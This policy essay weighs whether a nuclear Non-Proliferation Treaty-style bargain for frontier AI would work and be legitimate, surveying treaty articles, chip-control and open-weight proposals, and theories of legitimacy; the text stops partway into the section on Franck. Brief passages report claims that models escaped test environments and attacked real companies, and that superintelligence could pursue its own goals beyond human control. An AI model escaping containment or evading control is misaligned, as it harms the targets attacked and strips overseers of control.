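# Asking states to forgo frontier AI: the legitimacy of a non-proliferation bargain

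## What the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty asks and promises

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most states renounce nuclear weapons while five keep them. In return, the five promise not to spread the weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament, and all parties promise to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. According to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a page by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), 191 states have joined, more than have ratified any other arms limitation or disarmament agreement.

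Some people working on artificial intelligence (AI) now look to this arrangement as a model. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that superintelligent systems would probably one day need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, examined the comparison in the magazine Asterisk and found it useful in some places and misleading in others. An AI bargain like the one the NPT has rested on for more than half a century would ask most states to forgo a capability that a few retain, in exchange for benefits and promises from those few.

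### The exchange, article by article

The treaty classes the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom as nuclear-weapon states, and every other party as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever its technical ability. The full text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles, six of which contain most of the bargain.

Under Article I, each nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices or control over them to any recipient. It also promises not to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The article does not stop a nuclear-weapon state from building more or better weapons. Because the ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, one nuclear-weapon state may help another design its weapons.

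Under Article II, the counterpart to Article I, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The ban covers every nuclear explosive device, whatever its declared purpose. In 1974 India, which is not a party to the treaty, set off what it described as a peaceful nuclear explosive. A non-nuclear-weapon state that had joined the treaty could not lawfully have done the same.

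Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards, meaning the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. The article does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. No party, including those five, may provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Safeguards must not hamper the inspected states' economic or technological development.

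In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they respect Articles I and II. All parties also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those able to help others should do so, with due consideration for developing regions. The article sets no amount or schedule for this help.

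Article V offered a more concrete benefit. The diplomats who drafted the treaty expected nuclear explosions to have civilian uses, and the parties promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits at the lowest possible charge, excluding research and development costs. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* describes the article as effectively obsolete. Interest in such explosions faded, and all five nuclear-weapon states have since signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. This benefit therefore turned out to be worth very little, but non-nuclear-weapon states remained bound by the renunciation they had made partly in exchange for it.

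Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The article sets no deadline and provides for no inspectors. UNODA notes that it is nonetheless the only binding commitment to the goal of disarmament that the nuclear-weapon states have made in a multilateral treaty. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that every nuclear-armed state was still modernising its arsenal in 2025.

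Article X allows a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, and the notice must state what those events are. The withdrawing state itself judges whether the condition is met, and no other party has to consent.

A non-nuclear-weapon state must thus forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, the nuclear-weapon states must not spread nuclear weapons, must help it with civilian nuclear technology (a duty they share with other advanced suppliers) and must negotiate on disarmament, though the treaty leaves the outcome open. Some of these duties are easier to enforce than others. An inspector can establish whether uranium is missing from a store, but it is much harder to establish whether a government is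 negotiating in good faith.

### The cut-off date of 1 January 1967

Article IX separates the two classes by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. A state with an untested weapon would not have qualified. Nothing a state does after the cutoff can move it into the privileged class.

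France had tested in 1960 and China in 1964, so both qualified as nuclear-weapon states, although neither joined the treaty at the outset. China had not even taken part in the negotiations, as Vinod Kumar notes in his study of why India rejected the treaty. India had fought a border war with China in 1962 and had not carried out a nuclear test by the cut-off. In 1965, India and other non-aligned states had pressed for a balanced and non-discriminatory treaty, according to *NPT@50*, an account from the Indian defence research institute IDSA.

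Because of that date, India, Israel and Pakistan can still join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would require them to dismantle their weapons and place their nuclear material under international safeguards. South Africa ended its weapons programme in 1989, dismantled the six bombs it had built and joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1991.

A majority of parties cannot by itself change which states count as nuclear-weapon states. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of most parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Each of the five can therefore veto any change to its own status.

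### Members, holdouts and one departure

The total of 191 includes the Holy See, Palestine and, more awkwardly, North Korea. Hiroshima for Peace's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* lists four members of the United Nations that have never joined: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and has no nuclear weapons.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. On 12 March 1993 it announced its withdrawal, but it suspended the decision one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served its notice in 1993. The Arms Control Association knows of no definitive legal opinion on whether the withdrawal was valid. The other parties also disagree, so some counts give 190 members and others 191, according to Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation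 Treaty*. The dispute has made little difference to North Korea's conduct. It has carried out six nuclear tests since 2003, and CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non proliferation treaty* (2026) reports that its UN envoy said in May 2026 that the treaty did not bind it.

No other state has used Article X, though Iran is debating it. In September 2026, 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal, citing attacks on the country's nuclear facilities and "structural discrimination", according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. Iran's foreign ministry said in November that the country remained a party and had not decided to leave, according to *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*, a report in the Russian magazine Profil.

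### Nine nuclear-armed states and the forecasts of the 1960s

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Officials in the early 1960s feared many more. US President John F. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face a world with as many as 25.

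Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traced this warning to a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara expected eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually did, though not all by 1973, and South Africa later gave its weapons up.

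The forecasts do not support crediting the treaty with the whole difference between 25 and nine. Kennedy was answering a question about a nuclear test ban, and he described what might happen if the talks failed. A partial ban followed within months. McNamara's study distinguished states' ability to build nuclear weapons from their motivation to do so. For instance, it put Canada one to two years away from a possible first test but rated its motivation as very low. By January 1966, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature, American intelligence agencies expected only India to start a weapons programme in the next several years.

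The number of states able to build nuclear weapons has stayed well above the number that have them. The IAEA estimates that nearly 30 states have the ability, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building them. He likens the young treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier, and gives much of the credit for restraint to alliance guarantees, export controls, sanctions and a norm that developed over decades. On this account, the NPT is better evidence that widespread restraint is possible than that a treaty produces it by itself.

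### Frontier AI and who leads it

In an AI bargain, the capability that states forgo would be some part of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of data to write, answer questions, produce software and do other tasks. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Training and running these models takes computing power (compute), most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres.

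A model's weights are a file. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets it monitor customers, turn some away and withdraw the service. It can also publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot take back.

Compute is the nearest thing AI has to fissile material. Robichaud considers it the most likely choke point, because training a leading model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars when he wrote and the server clusters are large enough to locate and observe. Compute is also very unevenly distributed. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, writes that the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of global AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per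 cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for everyone else. He gives no source for these shares, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

On those figures, two states hold some 90 per cent of the key input to AI. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States and Russia have almost 86 per cent of all nuclear warheads, a similar concentration. The comparison is limited because data centres, unlike warheads, have many purposes. A share of the world's chips is also only a rough guide to who can build the most capable models.

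Within the leading countries, a small number of firms hold the capability. Miailhe counts twelve leading AI companies worldwide, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments own their nuclear weapons and can agree to give them up, but a government that promised restraint in AI would be making a promise about the conduct of private companies.

Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones, and what a bargain could achieve depends partly on how long that lag is. Once a state can download a comparable model for free, it no longer needs to train its own, so a promise not to build one would prevent little.

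### From the treaty's articles to an AI bargain

Each part of the NPT answers a question that the drafters of an AI agreement would also face.

| Part of the treaty | Nuclear rule | Question for an AI bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Article IX | States that tested before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states | Who may keep the capability, and by what criterion? |
| Articles I and II | The five do not transfer; the others do not acquire | What must asked states not build or obtain, and may leaders publish weights? |
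| Article VI | All parties negotiate towards disarmament | What do the leaders give up, and by when? |
| Article III | The IAEA inspects non-nuclear-weapon states | How does anyone check compliance, and do the leaders accept the same checks? |
| Articles IV and V | All parties may use and exchange peaceful technology | What do the leaders share, and can they later cut it off? |
| Articles VIII and X | The five can veto amendments; any party can leave | Who may refuse, change the terms or withdraw? |

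The treaty's cut-off date would be among the hardest provisions to carry over to AI. A nuclear explosion is a discrete event, so it is clear which states had set one off before 1967. But AI capability increases gradually, and a frontier model can soon become ordinary. A fixed date would keep the same leaders on the list long after the capability that put them there had stopped mattering.

The ban on transfer would reach further for AI than it does for nuclear weapons. Article I rules out transfer to "any recipient whatsoever". Applied to model weights, that wording would prohibit all open-weight releases, including those meant for domestic universities and small firms.

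The promise to share peaceful technology is also hard to carry over to AI. Power reactors are distinct from bombs, and inspectors can monitor the material that might turn a civilian programme into a military one. Robichaud argues that separating military from peaceful uses is not the main problem in AI, because safety experts worry just as much about powerful civilian systems that do not act as their makers intend. Leading states could therefore be promising to share the same model they were asking others to forgo.

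Withdrawal from an AI agreement could also leave other states less time to react than withdrawal from the NPT. A state that leaves the NPT without a stock of weapons material still has to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which takes time. A state leaving an AI agreement might need only the chips it already had and a set of weights it could download, so it could have frontier AI running before a three-month notice period like the NPT's ended.

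## Which AI capability states would be asked to forgo

A state forgoes a capability when it decides against having something it could have or could try to get. Sweden and Switzerland forwent nuclear weapons when they dropped their programmes because of the cost, according to a September 2026 Foreign Affairs essay that Minval Politika published in Russian. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria, which had not decided to give them up. Some of the AI measures that people describe as non-proliferation rely on a state deciding to forgo a capability, while others remove the choice.

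Proposals also differ in what a state would give up. It could be an input, such as advanced chips; an activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute; or the weights of a finished model. Some proposals cover something a model can do, such as breaking into other people's computer systems (offensive cyber capability). Others cover superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, which nobody has built yet.

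Public debate often runs four different requests together.

| Request | What the asked states give up | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-acquisition | Large stocks of advanced chips, unsupervised training, or freely downloadable weights | The leaders, and sometimes states that meet set conditions |
| Universal halt | Superintelligence, or training above a set amount of compute | Nobody |
| Denial of supply | Nothing by promise; suppliers withhold chips or access to models | The suppliers and the customers they approve |
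| Slower pace | Time, because the next models arrive later | Everyone keeps what they already have |

A single proposal can combine several of them. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez back a bill that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. The construction ban would impose a halt on one country, while the export ban would deny supply to others whether or not they agree.

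### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, designed the closest copy of the NPT in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He based it on the trade rule in Article III, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear supply. Belfield replaces nuclear material with state-of-the-art AI chips, and the IAEA with a new International AI Agency. Members of his Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of these chips to any state that had not been found compliant with the agency's safeguards.

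To comply, a state would have to regulate frontier AI at home and keep track of its chips. Regulation could include risk assessments before large training runs, protection of model weights against theft, audits of data centres and independent tests before release. A state that failed to comply could regain access later by correcting its rules.

The agreement would therefore ask for less than the NPT does. A state would give up only unsupervised frontier training, not frontier AI itself. The agreement would have no cut-off date, so newcomers could qualify. Members would also promise not to use their own chips for excessively risky training runs, whereas the NPT exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from safeguards.

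In practice, a few states would have great influence over who qualifies. The companies that dominate chip production are based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin as a body of US allies, without China. He proposes that chip makers and large buyers first record each chip in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Audits and security features on the chips would come next, and members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only after those steps.

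Belfield gives several reasons why this could work. The controls would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so they would not affect ordinary computing. These chips also go out of date within a few years, which makes stockpiling a poor defence against being cut off. Many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers.

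He also concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and that critics could say it divides states unfairly, as they say of the NPT. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the conditions. He answers the objection that the plan would antagonise China by arguing that existing export controls already cut China off, while his agreement would offer a way back. That reply shows only that the agreement is milder than the current controls, and it gives a state that now buys chips freely no reason to accept new conditions.

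The whole design depends on frontier models continuing to need ever more compute. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if developers found ways around that need.

### Mallaby's treaty against the spread of dangerous models

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, starts from finished models instead of chips. In a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, which the Washington Free Beacon quotes, he called for "an AI equivalent to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty" and for joint safety principles with China and other powers. He explained his reasoning in the podcast interview *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026).

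Mallaby distinguishes the risk of war between superpowers from the risk that criminals, terrorists or rogue states obtain a dangerous model. He thinks parity helped to prevent a superpower war during the Cold War and might help again. He accuses Washington of concentrating on its lead over China and ignoring the second risk.

Mallaby's example is Mythos, a model that the American developer Anthropic withheld from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. He puts Chinese developers about eight months behind the American frontier. He expects one of them to reach the same level and publish the weights, which would let any criminal organisation run the model without safeguards.

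States would thus be asked to forgo the open release of models above some level of danger. The United States and China would agree on the restriction, and Mallaby proposes loosening some American chip controls to obtain China's consent. Other countries could use the models as a service. A country with a responsible AI safety institute would also get its own "kill switch", the means to cut off a model's users, so that it would not depend on one in America.

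A ban on open-weight releases would require China to give up more than the United States. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that China promotes open-weight models, while the larger American firms generally keep their weights private and charge for access. The ban would also affect everyone abroad who downloads Chinese models.

The Washington Free Beacon counters that such a treaty comes too late, because Chinese hackers have already used an automated hacking system built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. This shows that some attack capability has spread, but not that Mythos-level capability has. A treaty could still cover models that nobody has yet published.

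### Miotti's prohibition for everyone

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants every state to forgo superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), an essay in the magazine Persuasion, he proposes that the United States ban it at home and then seek an international agreement to ban it everywhere. He repeated the call that September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published in TIME.

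Miotti includes the leaders because he thinks superintelligence would endanger its owner too. People control nuclear weapons, but he expects a superintelligent system to pursue its own objectives, and he sees no technical method that would keep people in control of it. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing them line by line, and they understand little of what happens inside. If he is right, a state would gain nothing by keeping superintelligence for itself, so the usual dispute over who may have the capability would be pointless.

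Miotti thinks the parties could enforce a ban because advanced AI needs scarce chips and large data centres, which use as much power as small cities and are visible to satellites. If an outsider tried to build the banned AI, the parties could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. He warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware may make such monitoring impossible within a few years.

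The definition is the weak point because inspectors cannot look for a system that has never existed, and Miotti names no measurable level at which permitted AI would become superintelligence. A working treaty would need a measurable substitute, such as the caps on training compute in the draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The lower the cap, the more ordinary AI the treaty would ban for everyone.

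A government that doubts Miotti's prediction would also see the ban differently. If superintelligence turned out to be controllable, the ban would deprive the leading country of an enormous advantage and give it reason to cheat. The proposal therefore depends on his claim that no country has an interest in building superintelligence.

### Denial of supply and a slower pace

Export controls require no commitment from the target state. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips, mainly to limit China's ability to buy or build them, and Belfield describes the result as the beginning of a de facto non-proliferation regime. But China made no promise, gets nothing in return and remains free to develop a substitute. On a visit in 2026 Mallaby found that Huawei, though behind the frontier, was making its own chips, designing models and running a cloud service.

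Suppliers can withhold models as well as chips. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and from Fable 5, a scaled-back version that Anthropic had released to the public. Anthropic responded by disabling both, as Miotti recounts. Foreign customers lost a product they were already using, though their governments had not agreed to forgo anything.

Experts disagree on whether denial works. Belfield judged the chip controls mostly successful in 2024. Mallaby has since argued in The New York Times that they failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). A former National Security Council official wants the United States to block Chinese access to the most advanced technology, according to the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming*. These experts are partly judging different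 things, since controls can make chips hard to obtain in quantity and still fail to stop a dangerous model from arriving some months later.

A slower pace would let every state keep its chips and models and would only delay the next ones. Thousands of AI company employees asked Washington in 2026 to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, after a pacing proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed those commitments.

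The effect on other states depends on who slows down. Mallaby estimates that Chinese developers are eight months behind American ones. If that is right, they could catch up if American developers stopped for eight months and Chinese progress continued at the same speed. If both slowed equally, American developers would keep their lead. A state with no frontier developer would wait longer for better models but have more time to prepare for them.

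### Enriched uranium and models that write code

A bargain that forbids weapons and permits peaceful use needs a way to tell the two apart. Uranium enrichment is the NPT's hardest case. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with less than 5 per cent, and weapons generally need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, and an operator who has made reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. The treaty does not prohibit enrichment, so a state can come close to building a bomb without violating it.

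An inspector can measure how much uranium a plant holds and how enriched it is, but no comparable measurement separates a peaceful AI model from a dangerous one. A model has to find the flaw in a program to repair it, and an attacker needs to find the same flaw. A model that becomes better at writing and checking software therefore tends to become better at breaking into it.

For this reason the Washington Free Beacon doubts that any sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while cyberattacks are commonplace. The objection has merit, because a state that renounced models with strong cyber skills would also lose a means of finding its own weaknesses before attackers did, whereas a state that renounced nuclear weapons could still run reactors.

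A limit on training compute is the nearest equivalent to an enrichment level. Belfield reports that 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations had emerged as a common threshold for extra scrutiny by 2024. Governments use the amount of computation as a proxy because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. The physics that makes 90 per cent enriched uranium suitable for weapons does not change, but governments have to revise a compute threshold over time. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, some 2,000 times the threshold, possible by 2030, and better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computation. Regulators also cannot tell from the amount of computation whether someone will use a model to write software or to attack it.

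Access to a model is easier to control when users rent it than when they have its weights. When attackers in Mexico used American models to steal data, Mallaby says, Anthropic and OpenAI could cut them off because the attackers were renting the models instead of running downloaded copies. A practical bargain would therefore let states use frontier models as a service but ask them to forgo possessing the weights. This would be less generous than the nuclear bargain, which lets states have safeguarded reactors on their own soil, because a state that rents a model has only a connection to someone else's machine.

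### Horowitz and Kahn's case against the nuclear framework

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn conclude that AI governance should not follow the nuclear model at all. They argue from three premises about how the technologies differ.

Their first argument is that AI is more general-purpose than nuclear technology. The most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. AI has uses across the economy, and most of its military uses will not be weapons. AI may help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, they write, but so may a physics doctorate, and governments do not regulate doctorates like weapons.

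Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, takes the opposite view in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* (2026). He cites Amodei's warning that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material, as well as incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked real companies. Horowitz and Kahn wrote before these incidents and before Mythos, when they could still call it uncertain whether the weapons risks were real or hypothetical. The newer evidence weakens that claim for cyberattacks, though not for biological weapons. It does not affect their claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, but that claim explains why states would lose a lot by giving AI up and does not show that AI is safe to spread.

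The next factor is excludability, the economists' term for how far one party can keep others from getting something. Bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, and few people can obtain either. Horowitz and Kahn see no equivalent in AI. Chips come closest, but smugglers reportedly move them to China on a large scale, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and more efficient algorithms reduce the number needed. Trained models are software and can be copied without limit. Since the nuclear regime is, in their words, "essentially an export cartel", a similar regime cannot work where its members control nothing that others lack.

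Belfield's figures on manufacturers are the best reply, because they show that the chip supply is currently more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. Horowitz and Kahn accept this, and they accept that export controls gain time, so the disagreement is mostly about how long the concentration will last. Their claim that it is temporary counts heavily against a treaty meant to last for decades, like the NPT, but much less against an agreement meant to last a few years.

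The remaining premise concerns strategic value. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, so a state either has the bomb or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Horowitz and Kahn allow for one exception, a superintelligence that gave its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

Miotti's argument rests entirely on that exception. Mallaby, by contrast, largely shares their doubt. He calls the belief that the first to reach superintelligence wins everything the "singularity delusion", because companies and armies take time to adopt new technology. He still wants a non-proliferation treaty, since a model can become dangerous in one respect, such as hacking, without giving its maker a decisive lead. Gradual progress makes it hard to say at what level of capability a ban should start, but it does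 not prove that no level should be banned.

Horowitz and Kahn prefer the model of standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which manage technologies that many states and people already have. That model fits most AI well, but it fits less well when a release cannot be undone. Rebecca Gibbons, in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to publishing a capability that anyone can use and improve. Neither the NPT nor aviation standards offer much guidance on that problem.

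### The 2025 review of nuclear analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, examines how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz searched academic databases and the web and selected 43 works that draw on nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. The works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

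Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Authors use it to describe rivalry more precisely, to learn from failed policies and to get ambitious ideas considered. They can learn even from a nuclear policy that would clearly not work for AI. This answers critics who dismiss all comparison, but it doesn't refute Horowitz and Kahn's main conclusion, because copying a treaty requires much closer similarity than learning from one. Hatz also excluded works on the analogy that didn't engage with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI, so her sample probably leans towards authors who find the comparison useful.

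Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. If they are right, the United States and China would have to reach an understanding with each other before they could usefully ask anything of other states. Hatz also notes that plans built on a club of advanced states risk deepening global inequality, a criticism the nuclear regime has faced too.

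### The cost to the asked states

States asked to forgo frontier AI would give up more under non-acquisition than under a universal halt, a slower pace or denial of supply. Under a universal halt nobody moves ahead, and the leaders give up the most because they are the ones trying to build superintelligence. A slower pace delays development. Denial of supply can cause the same shortage of chips as non-acquisition and offers no compensation, so it may hurt more in the short run. But the target keeps the right to build its own chips, buy elsewhere or download what others publish. A state that promises non-acquisition gives up those alternatives too, while the leaders keep improving their own AI. Because AI has so many uses, the loss would affect defence and most of the economy.

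How much a state loses depends on what it promises to forgo. Belfield expected the computing cluster for a frontier training run in 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Few governments could afford that, so most would give up little more than a theoretical option by promising not to train such models. States such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would lose more, because they have the money and want the chips.

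A government that could never train a frontier model can still download one with open weights and adapt it to its own languages and needs. A ban on open release would take from most states the only advanced AI that no foreign company or government can switch off, even though it sounds like a more modest request than a ban on training.

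## What makes a request to forgo a capability legitimate

A government might accept such a request because it fears punishment, expects to gain, or believes it ought to comply. *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (Hurd, 1999) treats these as separate ways of getting actors to follow rules, and only the last involves legitimacy. Where states comply out of fear, Hurd expects enforcers to spend heavily on surveillance, and compliance to drop when nobody is watching. That would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement, because its inspectors would have no measurement as clear as the enrichment level of uranium.

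### The right to ask, and the belief in that right

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane define legitimacy as the right to rule. Ruling includes issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience.

A state that can penalize others for refusing its request is in effect setting a rule, and it needs normative legitimacy to do so. This means having the right to make a rule or demand, so that others have reason to respect it apart from threats or rewards. A state that merely asks for restraint, and attaches no consequence to the answer, doesn't need that right, but Belfield's and Miotti's proposals go further by backing the request with chip restrictions or sanctions.

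Buchanan and Keohane call a reason to follow a rule content-independent if it does not depend on the merits of that particular rule. Someone who has joined a club and agreed to its rules has such a reason to follow even a rule she finds pointless. Similarly, a state might think a treaty's limit on training compute is too strict and still have reason to observe it until the parties change it. Content-independent reasons matter for AI because the parties would have to revise the limit often, and states that respected only the limits they agreed with could reopen the whole bargain each time.

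A request has sociological legitimacy when those it addresses believe the requester has the right to make it. The sociologist Max Weber studied legitimacy only in this sense, as a belief that makes people willing to obey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the political theorist David Beetham objected that power is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of their beliefs, not merely when they believe it is legitimate. The NPT's 191 members are at most evidence of sociological legitimacy, and weak evidence, since a government may have joined out of fear or for gain.

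Legitimacy also differs from legality, effectiveness and acceptance, which people often mistake for it. Governments can adopt a treaty by the correct procedure without settling whether anyone had the right to demand it. On effectiveness, the philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished an authority that gets people to act as it directs from one that gives them a reason to. American chip controls could stop every shipment to China without giving China a reason to respect them. Acceptance is not enough either, since a state may accept a rule only because it has no alternative.

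Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons why an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. First, people disagree about what justice requires, so almost no institution would qualify if full justice were the standard. Second, the world needs working institutions to become more just, so rejecting every imperfect one would hinder that progress. An AI treaty could therefore be somewhat unfair and still deserve support, and the right response to its faults would be to reform it.

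### Buchanan and Keohane's conditions

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their three-part standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council. They rejected the idea that such bodies must be democratic in the way states are, because no worldwide public or political structure exists through which everyone could have an equal say.

The first condition they set is the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They presume that an institution without this consent is illegitimate, but they allow exceptions. For instance, a democracy fighting an unjust war could not make an institution set up to restrain such wars illegitimate just by objecting to it. The condition is awkward for AI because China is not a democracy, so its consent would add nothing to a bargain's legitimacy, though no bargain would work without it.

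The second part consists of three tests of what an institution does:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, liberty and subsistence. A limit on AI training would normally pass, though sanctions that cut off a country's food supply to enforce it might not.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that states could not otherwise obtain. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would provide significantly more without excessive costs of changing over. Those who want an NPT for AI would therefore have to show that it beats the standards bodies that Horowitz and Kahn prefer.
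- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must not depart egregiously from its own procedures and goals. In the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food under sanctions, more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and UN bodies did not follow their own accountability procedures.

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these tests it passes and the more fully it passes them, but it does not need to pass every test in full.

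The last part concerns information, because outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution passes the three tests. Buchanan and Keohane therefore require it to explain its main policies publicly and release what critics need to check them. If it persistently refuses, outsiders may presume that it fails the tests, just as a buyer may assume a used car is faulty when the dealer won't let a mechanic inspect it. Outsiders must also be able to challenge whom the institution answers to. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. An AI agency that reported its test results only to the leaders would have the same fault.

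The main objection concerns fairness. Buchanan and Keohane concede that a ban on human rights violations does not resolve the complaint that rich countries dominate an institution and take an unjustifiably large share of its benefits. They leave that complaint to continuing, informed debate. This is sensible in most areas, but the main dispute in a non-proliferation-style bargain is over the unequal shares, and debate helps only if it can change the terms. Under the NPT, a single nuclear-weapon state can veto any change to the terms.

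### Franck's account of why states feel bound

International law has very little enforcement behind it, yet most states follow most of its rules much of the time, even when this is not in their short-term interest, as the legal scholar Thomas Franck observed in *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988). His explanation is that states feel drawn to comply with a rule when they believe it was made and is applied through the right process. His *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* lists four properties that strengthen this belief.

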